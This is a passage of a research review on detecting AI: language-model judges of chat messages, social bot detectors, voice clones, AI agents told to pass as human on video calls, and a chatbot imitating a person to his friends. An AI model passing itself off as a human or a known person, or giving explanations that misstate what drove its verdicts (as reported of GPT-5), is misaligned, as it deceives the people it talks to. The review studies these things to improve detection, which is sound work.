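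Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated human from AI messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the wording of the question, which corresponds to a d′ between 0.7 and 1.8. For GPT-5.4, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.73. Opus could distinguish the messages moderately or even well, but it answered "AI" only when the evidence was so strong that its verdicts were almost useless. Having it choose between two messages would have removed this bias, as it did for GPT-5 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

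Hager and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models nearly always recognised machines without a persona, but did only a little better than chance when the machine had one.

| Judge | All games | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero performs more steadily, but it was right only 59 per cent of the time against ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. The researchers describe GPTZero as relying on how predictable a text's words are to a language model, which would explain this weakness. GPTZero is therefore good at detecting language models in particular, and a machine built in some other way might get past it. DetectGPT, an older open-source detector that also uses word probabilities, scored 46 per cent on the full set, so the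 method does not guarantee success.

The term "AI judge" also covers systems of very different ability. In the same benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 40 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 46 per cent. Extra reasoning hardly helped Opus 4.6 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. The successful judges were all newer than the machines they judged and may have seen similar output in training, so their scores may not hold for machines of their own generation.

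Laubrock's main experiment looked inside smaller models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to see where their judgement went wrong. A "probe", a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could separate human from AI chat messages with a median d′ of 1.35. A classifier that only counted words in the messages reached 1.73. But when the finished models were asked to tell these messages apart, their d′ ranged from −0.81 to 0.28. The text and the models' internal activity both contained evidence of who wrote each message, but the models either did not use this evidence in their answers or used it backwards.

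Several of the models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. In a separate experiment, people judged the same messages with an AUC of 0.82, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3, and were not misled in the same way.

Post-training, which turns a program that continues text into a helpful assistant, caused part of the problem. Across six pairs of models, it lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, although some models improved on some kinds of text. Showing a model 16 correctly labelled examples before each judgement usually helped, so part of the problem was that models associated the wrong cues with AI. But the assistants still did worse than the same models before post-training.

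Training on correct examples of one kind of text can worsen judgements of another. Laubrock trained one model on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. After training, its answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it tended to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. This happened because features typical of AI in news can be typical of people in chat. Human experts who have learned their cues from articles could make the same mistake, though nobody in these experiments tested them on both articles and chat.

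Even an accurate AI judge may not explain its verdicts correctly. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to explain each of its choices and compared its reasons with the features that actually predicted them. GPT-5's explanations cited detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of a machine, but it tended to judge text with these features to be human. People's explanations matched their choices better, though their choices were less accurate. A moderator who asks a model why it flagged an account as AI may therefore get a plausible explanation that cites features the model actually treated as signs of a person.

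## Judging accounts instead of conversations

A chat partner may leave only a few messages to judge, but a social media account has a record built up over months or years. The record includes the account's creation date, when and how often it posts, its connections to other accounts, and how its owner filled in the profile. An operator can rewrite the profile description in seconds but cannot change the creation date.

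People usually see only part of this record. A profile page shows a name, a picture, a join date, and post and follower counts, while software can also measure the gaps between thousands of posts or compare many accounts at once. Penn Engineering's *Social media bots may appear human* describes an analysis in which individual bots seemed ordinary, with average levels of enthusiasm, agreeableness and negativity. Human accounts varied widely on these traits, but the bots clustered in a narrow range, a pattern that someone reading a few posts at a time would be unlikely to notice.

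### How detectors use the record

Botometer, from Indiana University, has been the most widely used bot detector for Twitter (now X). According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026), it takes about a thousand measurements of an account's posts, emotional tone, connections and timing. A classifier trained on labelled examples turns these into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts. Botometer stopped in July 2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data, and returned in September 2024 with past scores only.

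*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer detector built for bots that use language models, combines the profile with two other kinds of evidence. It writes an account's activity as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, then compresses the string like a computer file. The string shrinks more when the activity is repetitive. TRACE-Bot also runs two AI-text detectors on every post and uses the average, spread and extremes of their scores, which may reveal more than the score of any single short post.

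An account's history may be better evidence than its text. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared the two on 2,432 Twitter accounts. A classifier that used only the profile and history, such as account age and follower counts, had an AUC of 0.977 (a d′ of about 2.8). One that used only the account's description and a sample tweet had an AUC of 0.830 (a d′ of about 1.35). Adding this text to the history raised the AUC only to 0.981. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to look more like people's, the text classifier got worse and the history classifier hardly changed. This is encouraging, since a better language model doesn't make an account older. However, the accounts date from around 2018, so none of the bots used a modern language model.

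### High scores on familiar bots

Katyal's accounts may also have been unusually easy to classify. Forty-six per cent of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1 per cent of the bots. In Elmas's much larger sample of active Twitter accounts, only 0.35 per cent were verified. Katyal's classifier may therefore have partly learned to separate well-known accounts from obscure ones, which would make an ordinary person with few followers look like a bot.

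Other collections have similar flaws. Fast Company Middle East reports that researchers nearly matched the accuracy of bot detectors with trivial checks, such as whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" or had liked more than 16 tweets. Another researcher quoted in the article says some collections came from searches for particular hashtags, so a detector can learn to recognize the hashtag instead of learning how bots behave.

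The collections of bots driven by language models also have problems. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5 per cent of accounts in the Fox8-23 collection and 97.5 per cent in BotSim-24. But the bots in BotSim-24 came from a simulation, and those in Fox8-23 were real accounts that had openly revealed themselves as bots. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) warns that detectors that do well on Fox8-23 may struggle with more advanced bots, and reports that text from larger models is harder to detect. The human accounts in Fox8-23 also came from older collections, the latest from 2019. Any account in Fox8-23 created after that must therefore be a bot, and TRACE-Bot uses the creation date as one of its inputs.

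Bot detection results vary widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2019 to 2024, cites accuracy above 98 per cent in some tests, while in others up to 29.6 per cent of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection.

A harder test is to give detectors a kind of bot that is new to them. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) did this with data from an experiment whose organisers had planted the bots and so knew which accounts they were. The bots used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to adjust their behaviour as they went along. Two conventional detectors, each trained on three older datasets in turn, were right about 38 to 56 per cent of the accounts, and language models acting as detectors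 were right about 48 to 53 per cent. One detector labelled every account a bot and was right 51 per cent of the time, so the others were hardly better than guessing.

Accuracy rose to between 60 and 72 per cent when La Gatta and colleagues retrained the detectors on accounts from the same experiment. A platform facing a new campaign would not have such labelled examples at the start.

### Who decides which accounts are bots

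In most research on real accounts, nobody knows for certain which ones are bots. Some researchers ask people to review the profiles, as in Katyal's collection. The reviewers judge much the same evidence that the detector is trained on, so a high score may show only that the detector has learned to judge as they do.

*Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network* describes another method, which is to set up "honeypots", very simple accounts that should not interest ordinary users, so that whoever follows them is probably a bot or a spammer. This gives more independent evidence but mostly finds accounts that follow others indiscriminately, so a detector trained on those accounts may miss a bot that chooses its contacts more carefully.

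Researchers can also use the verdicts of existing detectors as labels. But *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Gangani and colleagues, 2025) points out that detectors often disagree about the same account and give no measure of how uncertain they are. Keeping only accounts on which two detectors agree removes the obvious conflicts, but detectors that use similar features can make the same mistakes.

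These errors carry over into estimates of how common bots are. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* lists several influential estimates, including a 2018 Pew Research Center report that automated accounts posted two-thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites. Another study attributed 19 per cent of tweets during the 2016 American presidential election to social bots.

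Even a very good detector can give a false estimate of how many accounts are bots. According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, Botometer's fourth version had an AUC of 0.99 under test conditions. With normally distributed scores and an unbiased cut-off, such a detector would still flag about 5 per cent of people as bots, even on a platform that had no bots.

### How well people judge Twitter profiles

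In September 2020, 113 Americans in Kenny's 2022 study judged 50 Twitter accounts that had been active in politics during the 2018 midterm elections. They saw each account on one screen, with its picture, description, joining date, follower numbers and a tweet. They knew to look out for bots, but they could not open the full profile.

Kenny labelled the accounts using scores from Botometer and a second detector, Bot-hunter. Kenny chose accounts with similar scores from both, spread evenly from almost certainly human to almost certainly a bot. Accounts with an estimated bot probability above 50 per cent counted as bots, so half the accounts counted as bots and half as humans.

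Participants were only modestly able to tell human accounts from bots. Kenny's statistical model gives a d′ of about 0.4 between an account that is certainly human and one that is certainly a bot. Most of the accounts were less clear-cut, and the model implies a d′ of only about 0.2 between a typical account in the "human" half and a typical one in the "bot" half. Participants also leaned strongly towards answering "human", with a 76 per cent chance of doing so when the model held other factors constant.

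The abstract's conclusion that participants were more averse to mistaking bots for humans appears to be a mistake. It conflicts with this leaning, and the full paper's discussion and list of key points state the reverse. Kenny also suggests that participants may have believed that most accounts are human, in which case their leaning need not reflect a view about which error is worse.

How much this shows about real bots depends on how accurate the two detectors were. When Kenny rechecked the accounts about a year after the detectors had scored them, Twitter had suspended seven of the 13 with scores above 75 per cent and none of those with scores below 25 per cent. Twitter suspends accounts for other reasons too, but the scores evidently reflected a real difference between the accounts.

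The middle of the range is much less certain. If the scores were accurate probabilities, someone who knew which accounts were bots would agree with the "bot" and "human" labels only about three-quarters of the time. That person's answers would still have followed the scores far more closely than the participants' did, so imperfect labels do not explain all of the poor performance.

People who reported more experience with social media were worse at telling bots from humans. Kenny suggests that frequent users convince themselves they can recognise bots because nobody tells them when they are wrong.

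### Scores, training and warnings

Kenny (2023), in *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training*, tested three ways to help people judge 60 Twitter accounts, this time with answers from three detectors. In one experiment, some participants saw a bot score, others received a warning about social bots, and a control group got no help. A second experiment compared the score with a training video on rules of thumb for recognising bots. The score improved participants' performance and reduced their overconfidence in both experiments. The video helped somewhat less than the score, and the warning had no effect.

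The result for the score shows that people will use a detector's advice, but not that the advice makes their judgments more accurate. In the 2022 study, the "bot indicator score" was the detectors' combined estimate, which also served as the answer key. If the second study used the same kind of score, participants who followed it were almost copying the answers. The video is better evidence that people can learn to judge accounts, although they may have learned to judge them as detectors do.

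The warning's failure is easier to understand, because everyone in the experiment already had to decide whether each account was a bot, so a warning could hardly alert them to the possibility. It might do more for people who are scrolling through posts without thinking about bots. Kenny also found that participants rarely wanted to share content from an account they had labelled a bot, even when they agreed with the content, so a judgement about an account can affect how far its message spreads.

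### Confidence and guesses about numbers

In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined what people believe about bots. (This is a different team from the one that studied undisclosed teammates.) The researchers recruited 964 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant opened 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, and labelled each one "human" or "bot" without learning the right answer.

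Participants' average guess at the share of social media accounts that were bots rose from 31.9 per cent before the task to 37.8 per cent after it. Estimates for Twitter were lower. The company acknowledged in 2021 that 5 per cent of its accounts might be false or spam, Elon Musk claimed up to 20 per cent, and a 2017 academic estimate was 9 to 15 per cent. Yan and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the number of bots. That is plausible, but participants were asked about all social media, not only Twitter, and people use the word "bot" for anything from spam to fake profiles.

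The increase after the task may be a reaction to the profiles, because people tend to treat a small sample as typical and half of these profiles were bots. But the study had no control group that answered the question twice without seeing any profiles, so repeating the question may have caused some of the increase.

Even after the increase, participants thought that most accounts belonged to people. If Kenny's participants had similar beliefs, they were sensible to lean towards answering "human", although this did not suit a test in which half of the accounts were bots.

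Participants' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. Before the task, they rated their ability to recognise bots at 4.8 out of 7 on average, and each extra point went with only about one percentage point more accuracy. After the task, the average rating fell to 4.2, and ratings no longer had a clear relationship with accuracy. People whose confidence rose did slightly worse than others. How often participants used Twitter made no difference to their accuracy. Kenny's finding that experience makes people worse therefore remains uncertain, but there is no sign that experience makes them better.

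These accuracy figures are partly circular. Yan and colleagues started with Botometer scores, had two of the researchers label the profiles, and then checked the labels against the majority verdict of a politically balanced group of participants. Botometer scores were inconclusive for the ambiguous profiles, so those labels depended on the two researchers and the participants. If most people share a misconception about an account, the majority verdict will not expose it.

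Participants also thought that bots influenced other people more than themselves. On a five-point scale, they rated the influence on others at 3.1 and on themselves at 2.0, and both ratings rose after the task. In the second experiment, the share who wanted much stricter rules for bots grew from 27.1 to 38.6 per cent. Yan and colleagues link this partly to people's loss of confidence in their own ability, though the relationship was weak.

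### Calling opponents bots

In Kenny's 2022 study, participants were more likely to call an account a bot if its politics differed from their own. Both liberals and conservatives did this, but liberals did it more. Kenny calls this "myside bias", the tendency to examine a message less critically when it supports one's own views.

This shift in suspicion can also lead people to accuse more real opponents, so it doesn't show that they are better at catching bots on the other side. Kenny's paper is inconsistent on whether they are. According to the abstract, participants were better at telling bots from humans when the accounts held opposing views, but according to the discussion, they were better with accounts they agreed with. The results also differed between liberals and conservatives, so only the shift in suspicion is clear.

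Yan and colleagues cite two 2021 experiments on the same problem as evidence that people may dismiss accounts with opposing political views by labelling them bots. One is *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, by Wischnewski and colleagues, and the other is Yan and colleagues' own *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*.

People who call an account a bot may not believe it is one. Elmas summarises research by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2024), who found that Twitter users increasingly called others bots to discredit and dehumanise them in political arguments. This harms the people accused and makes public accusations a poor record of what users suspect.

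Private checks are more informative because there is no audience to impress. Elmas examined requests that people sent to Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023. Removing automated and bulk requests left about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts. People tended to check accounts that posted political, promotional or cryptocurrency content.

The people requesting checks did not mainly check new accounts or those with computer-generated names. The typical checked account was 1,418 days old, compared with 728 days for other active accounts, and 9.6 per cent of checked accounts had a name ending in a long string of digits, compared with 8.8 per cent of the others. In Katyal's collection, by contrast, bots were on average almost a thousand days younger than human accounts. People may therefore make little use of age as a clue, though they also have more chances to come across older accounts.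 The requests do not show why people made them, and some may have been checking a friend or themselves.

### Adding people's reports to a detector

Elmas found that accounts that many people suspected had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended later. This suggests that a group's suspicions are better evidence than one person's, and La Gatta and colleagues could test the idea on accounts whose status they knew.

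The data came from DartPost, a social network built for research. For five days, 80 bots ran four campaigns there, including one for a wealth tax and one on the safety of genetically modified food. The organisers recruited 225 people, but only 86 actively took part, 32 of them every day. Participants could report suspected bots at the end of each day and earned a bonus for accuracy, but nobody told them whether they were right. They did not improve over the five days.

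Participants reported 77 accounts, of which 42 were bots. Bots made up 26 per cent of all accounts, 47 per cent of those with one report and 63 per cent of those with two. Of the seven accounts with four reports, six were bots. Repeated reports were therefore good evidence that an account was a bot, but 38 of the 80 bots were never reported.

La Gatta and colleagues then combined the reports with the retrained detectors, giving more weight to participants who had judged well.

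| Method | Accuracy | Accused accounts that were bots | Bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports | 64.5% | 67.2% | 51.3% |
| Most accurate single detector | 71.9% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| Detectors combined | 77.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Detectors and people combined | 79.5% | 87.1% | 67.5% |

Adding people's reports to the combined detectors reduced false accusations but caught no more bots. Accuracy rose by only 1.8 percentage points, or at most about six of the 305 accounts. The number may be smaller, because the scores must come from a smaller set in which about half of the accounts were bots. La Gatta and colleagues describe a test on all 305 accounts, but the detector that called everything a bot was right 51 per cent of the time, and on the full set it would have been right only 26 per cent of the time.

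The weighting also gave the human reports an advantage, because La Gatta and colleagues calculated each participant's reliability from the correct answers to the same experiment, which a platform would not know in advance. They suggest that a platform could estimate reliability through regular audits instead. *Augmenting Social Bot Detection with Crowd-Generated Labels* takes a related approach, in which software estimates how credible each user's accusation is before using it to improve detection.

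The comparisons between groups of participants deserve much less weight because some of the groups were small. La Gatta and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of bots caught. The 14 people with at most a bachelor's degree scored 0.542, while the 72 with a master's or higher degree scored 0.068. The 25 participants aged 35 or over scored 0.570, while the 61 younger ones scored 0.344. Men made up 84 per cent of the recruits, and almost everyone had a degree.

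The group scores are also hard to reconcile. If they are averages over individuals, the scores for the two education groups imply an overall average of about 0.15, while the scores for men and women imply about 0.45 for the same 86 people. These figures are too unreliable to support the claim that education makes people worse at recognising bots.

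## Imitated voices and imitated acquaintances

Some people who have lost the ability to speak use a device that talks in a synthetic copy of their old voice. A friend who hears it on the phone may recognize the caller correctly, but would be wrong to think that a human is speaking. A friend fooled by a human impressionist is right that a human is speaking but wrong about who it is. The clues differ too, since a mechanical rhythm suggests a machine, while the wrong accent suggests a different speaker.

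### Telling synthetic voices from real ones

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared recordings of 40 people with two kinds of AI voice from the company ElevenLabs. The generic voices belonged to no real person, and the researchers chose only their sex, age and accent. The clones imitated the 40 speakers, using about four minutes of recordings from each. Fifty British listeners heard one sentence from each real and generic voice and judged whether it was human or AI-generated. Another 50 did the same for the same real voices and the clones.

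Lavan and colleagues treat the human voice as the signal. The figures here treat the AI voice as the signal, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Listeners' average d′ was 1.30 for generic voices and 0.10 for clones, and c was 0.38 and 0.29 respectively. Both groups were therefore reluctant to say "AI", but only the group that heard generic voices could tell them from human voices reasonably well. The 95 per cent interval for d′ with clones runs from about −0.02 to 0.22, which is consistent with a slight ability at most.

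A third group heard all the voices together and also had a low d′ for clones, 0.13. The paper gives this group's d′ for generic voices as 2.93, which is probably a mistake, because the group called 72 per cent of the real voices and 39 per cent of the generic ones human, which gives a d′ of about 0.86.

Listeners called the 40 real recordings human 81 per cent of the time when the other voices were generic, but only 62 per cent when the others were clones. Convincing fakes apparently made people doubt real speakers. The real speakers may also have been harder to recognise than usual, because the researchers had removed breaths and other noises from every clip.

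Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found more doubt about real voices in a much larger online game. They collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people, with fakes from 138 speech systems, and compared the results with those from a 2021 version of the game that used 13 older systems.

| Test | AI voices called AI | Real voices called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 59% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.38 |
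| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71% | 36% | 0.92 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recordings, not worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. Their figures only partly support this. If listeners had merely become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, about 80 per cent instead of 71. The fall in d′ means they had more trouble telling real recordings from fake ones. The listeners themselves may not have changed, since the fakes were different and at least some of the real recordings were new. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and listeners caught only 61 per cent of them.

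Players learned the right answer after each clip. Their accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15, although weaker players may have given up sooner. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 listeners a short training session. The training changed how the listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not improve their judgements, so they may have registered differences they could not use.

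### Recognising the speaker

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs clones of 220 Americans to test separately whether listeners could tell if a voice was human and whether they could tell whose it was. In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without having been told that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for every pair from one real speaker, for 83 per cent of pairs that matched a real speaker with their clone, and for 11 per cent of pairs from two different people with similar voices.

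Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real. They identified 61 per cent of the clones and mistook 33 per cent of the real voices for AI, a d′ of about 0.73. The clones were therefore better at sounding like a particular person than at sounding real, though imperfect at both. In the identity test, 59 per cent of listeners accepted every genuine pair, but only 27 per cent accepted every pair with a clone. Because different people took the two tests, the results don't show how often a listener both recognises a speaker and notices that the voice is synthetic.

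Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. The advice is sensible but untested. The listeners only heard recordings, and the clones' unscripted clips repeated words a real person had spoken.

The listeners were also comparing strangers, whereas people on the phone usually compare a voice with their memory of somebody they know. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, cite an experiment in which people recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37 per cent of the time. Judging their ability would also require knowing how often they called the professor's real voice fake. In Gohsen and colleagues' own experiment, thirty people listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and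 doing a simple memory task at the same time did not generally make them less accurate.

Friends may hear something in a clone that strangers miss. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones no more trustworthy, attractive or competent than the recordings, and sometimes less so. A group of 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. These ratings concern character, not who was speaking. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people often recognised the familiar voice behind a cloned character, but the voice did not bring back their whole impression of the person. A listener can therefore recognise a voice without having decided whether that person is speaking.

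### Conversations with a speech system

Sounding human in conversation takes more than reading a sentence well. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 28 people hold short spoken conversations with nine systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. By September 2025, 397 other people had listened to recordings of these conversations and of conversations between people, and judged whether the second speaker was human. None of the systems passed the test. Listeners judged them human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time across the nine systems, and judged real people human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

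The systems were weaker in how they spoke than in what they said. Raters who scored 18 features of each conversation judged them close to people on logic and memory. But the systems spoke with an even rhythm, stressed the wrong words, rarely used fillers such as "um", and expressed little convincing emotion. They also agreed and praised too much, treating an ordinary travel plan as a brilliant idea. A more natural voice would solve only some of these problems. Two speech programs that read out prepared dialogues, and so did not have to understand or answer anybody, passed as human more often than most of the conversational systems, but still only 36 per cent of the time.

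Li and colleagues could not measure how much timing and interruption reveal. They evened out the pauses in all the recordings and discarded many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems could not yet interrupt. Their listeners therefore had less evidence than someone talking to one of these systems would have.

In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on live video calls with AI agents, without altering the timing of the conversations. The agents had synthetic faces and voices and were instructed to pass as human. Participants did not know in advance that they would be talking to an AI. The agents took 3.8 seconds to reply on average, compared with about a quarter of a second between people, and said 46 per cent more words in about the same speaking time. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent of participants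 said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1 per cent said they had never realised.

This contrasts sharply with Yan and colleagues' text chats, where people without a warning could hardly identify AI teammates even when asked. A face and a voice may trigger suspicion that text alone does not. However, participants were asked how long they took to realise that they were talking to an AI, which gave away the answer and invited hindsight bias. The study also had no human partners, so nobody knows how many people would have suspected a real person on a poor connection of being an AI. Participants mentioned unnatural movement most often, followed by tone of voice and, much less often, delays, so the same agents might have been more convincing on the phone.

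Some vocal clues are already becoming less reliable. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people judged 16 clips from simulated scam calls and were right less often than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and expressiveness, which newer speech systems can imitate. This does not contradict the results for live calls, because the clips were recordings, and in a live call a machine also has to respond in time.

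Neither Li and colleagues nor Barrington, Bohacek and Farid had judges talk live to both a person and a machine, so it is still unknown whether a newer speech system could pass a spoken version of the three-party test.

### A machine that imitates a friend

*Who are you?* presents the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats by text with two players and has to decide which is a particular person the judge knows. The researchers first tried it without a machine. Ten groups of three friends discussed problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, while one friend imitated another. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing, though the true rate could be anywhere from 39 to 73 per cent.

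The machine imitated the paper's lead author, a 29-year-old man. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, with no extra training. For each reply, it searched an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his contacts had exchanged over ten years on six platforms. It combined the relevant passages with his 2,400-word autobiography, his personality test results and a description of his writing style. The judges were 20 friends and colleagues who had known him for 2 to 13 years and did not know that an AI would take part.

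| Players | Judges chose the AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and a friend, both imitating the author | 7 of 10 rounds | 40–89% |
| AI and the author himself | 7 of 20 rounds | 18–57% |

Neither result differs significantly from chance. When the author took part, his friends identified him 65 per cent of the time, a d′ of about 0.54, but the interval ranges from no ability to considerable ability. He was also at a disadvantage because he was answering two judges at once. The friends had already seen the machine's messages in an earlier round, which could have helped or misled them.

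After the games, the researchers asked the 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI, and only 6 said they had suspected it. But 13 had correctly picked the author over the machine, so at least 7 identified their friend without suspecting that the other player was a machine. They presumably thought it was another friend doing an impression.

The machine tended to overdo the author's habits, repeating one of his greetings and using too many emojis. It also let an insult pass when he would have pushed back. Strangers would probably have missed these signs. *Who are you?* cites another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations based on a volunteer's private messages failed to convince the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

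### Shared memories and codewords

The rules of the Personal Imitation Game excluded the questions friends would naturally ask, such as what one gave the other for a birthday. The game therefore mainly tested whether people could recognise a friend's manner, and the machine might have done worse under free questioning. A shared memory still helped one judge. The author mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party, and the machine received the message but did not respond to the reference.

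A correct answer is stronger evidence of identity when an impostor is less likely to know it. Suppose a real friend would remember the answer 90 per cent of the time and a stranger would guess it 5 per cent of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the speaker is the friend by 18. If the impostor can search the friend's old messages and would find the answer 75 per cent of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

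Software can already search such archives. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read a user's Apple Messages, and anybody who breaks into an account could give a machine the same material. Asking about a memory that neither friend has written down is safer, but people forget, so a wrong answer doesn't prove the speaker is an impostor.

Families can agree on a codeword instead of relying on memories. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes staged scam calls involving seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from a number they trusted. Recipients found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive. The only immediate defence participants saw was a codeword that a scammer could not easily work out.

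A family codeword works however good the voice clone is, because copying somebody's voice does not reveal the word. It fails if the family has sent it in a message that the scammer can read, or if the scammer tricks somebody into saying it. A correct codeword shows only that the caller knows it. The caller could be the relative, somebody the relative told, or an AI agent the relative has asked to ring for them.

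## Whether failed detection undermines trust

A family with a codeword no longer depends on how a caller sounds. Strangers online rarely have anything like it, so people's poor record at spotting machines seems to threaten the trust between them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People take humanlike conversation as evidence that they are dealing with a human.
2. For ordinary judges, humanlike conversation is now weak evidence of this.
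3. Much of the trust that people place in one another online rests on that evidence.
4. Much online trust is therefore unwarranted, or will collapse.

Trust is unwarranted when people lack good reasons for it, and it collapses when they stop acting on it. Unwarranted trust can remain intact, as when someone sends money to a swindler. People can also withdraw trust that was warranted, as when they delete a friend's message because it reads like ChatGPT. Failed detection can even delay a collapse, because an undetected machine gives people no reason to be more careful.

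### How conversation became a weak signal

Signalling theory, which biologists and economists developed, explains why some signs of a hidden quality stay reliable and others don't. Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* applied it to Usenet, a network of discussion groups popular in the 1990s. An assessment signal is hard to produce without the quality it advertises. A stag, for example, needs strength to grow and carry big horns. A conventional signal is linked to the quality only by custom. Anybody can wear a T-shirt that says "Powerlifter", and if enough weak people do so, the shirt is no longer evidence of strength. But a conventional signal can survive some cheating, as long as cheats remain a small enough share of its users.

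*Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) states that a signal is reliable only if faking it costs more than it brings in. Suppose an hour of friendly chat with a stranger earns a swindler $3 on average. Paying a person $5 to do the chatting loses money, but using an AI agent that costs 20 cents makes $2.80. Penalties can make faking unprofitable again if they cost the swindler more than $2.80 per conversation on average.

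Until recently, only humans could hold a long conversation, so doing so was close to an assessment signal of being human, meaning one that is hard to produce without the quality it indicates. It was never a signal of honesty. Now that language models can also hold long conversations, doing so is more like a conventional signal, which is easy to fake.

People rely on the signal, though often without thinking about it. Participants who unknowingly worked with AI teammates, for instance, were less likely to accuse a teammate of being an AI if it wrote conversationally. The second premise also holds for short text chats with strangers. In the same experiment, the odds that a teammate was an AI were only 1.15 times as high after an accusation, and the counts imply that the odds that a teammate was human were about 1.07 times as high after a verdict of "human". The premise holds less well for undisguised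 assistants, live video calls and old friends.

But weak evidence doesn't by itself make trust unwarranted, because people can reasonably presume that strangers are human where machines are rare. In a forum where 95 per cent of users are human, a "human" verdict as weak as the one above raises the probability that a user is human only to 95.3 per cent. If half the users were machines, the same verdict would be right only about 52 per cent of the time, and a reader might not notice any difference between the two forums.

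### What employers did when writing became cheap

Job applications show how people behave once a signal is easy to fake. On the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* A letter tailored to the job used to show the applicant's skill and effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely applications on the site matched the job postings. Before language models were in wide use, employers paid a premium for tailored applications. Afterwards the premium disappeared, according to Stehlík's (2025) summary, also called *Making talk cheap*.

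*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a study of a cover-letter tool on the same site, suggests why. It found that access to the tool made letters more tailored and brought applicants more callbacks, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. A good letter therefore became a less reliable sign of a good writer.

These employers stopped paying for one signal, but they could still compare bids and past work. Recruiters may even value a letter more when they believe it is genuine. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Empiricrafting's interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, describes conditions in which AI makes people's signals more alike and others in which it reveals differences in skill more clearly.

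Employers eventually find out whether an applicant can do the job, but someone chatting with a stranger may never learn that the stranger was a machine. Trust in conversation could therefore adjust much more slowly.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

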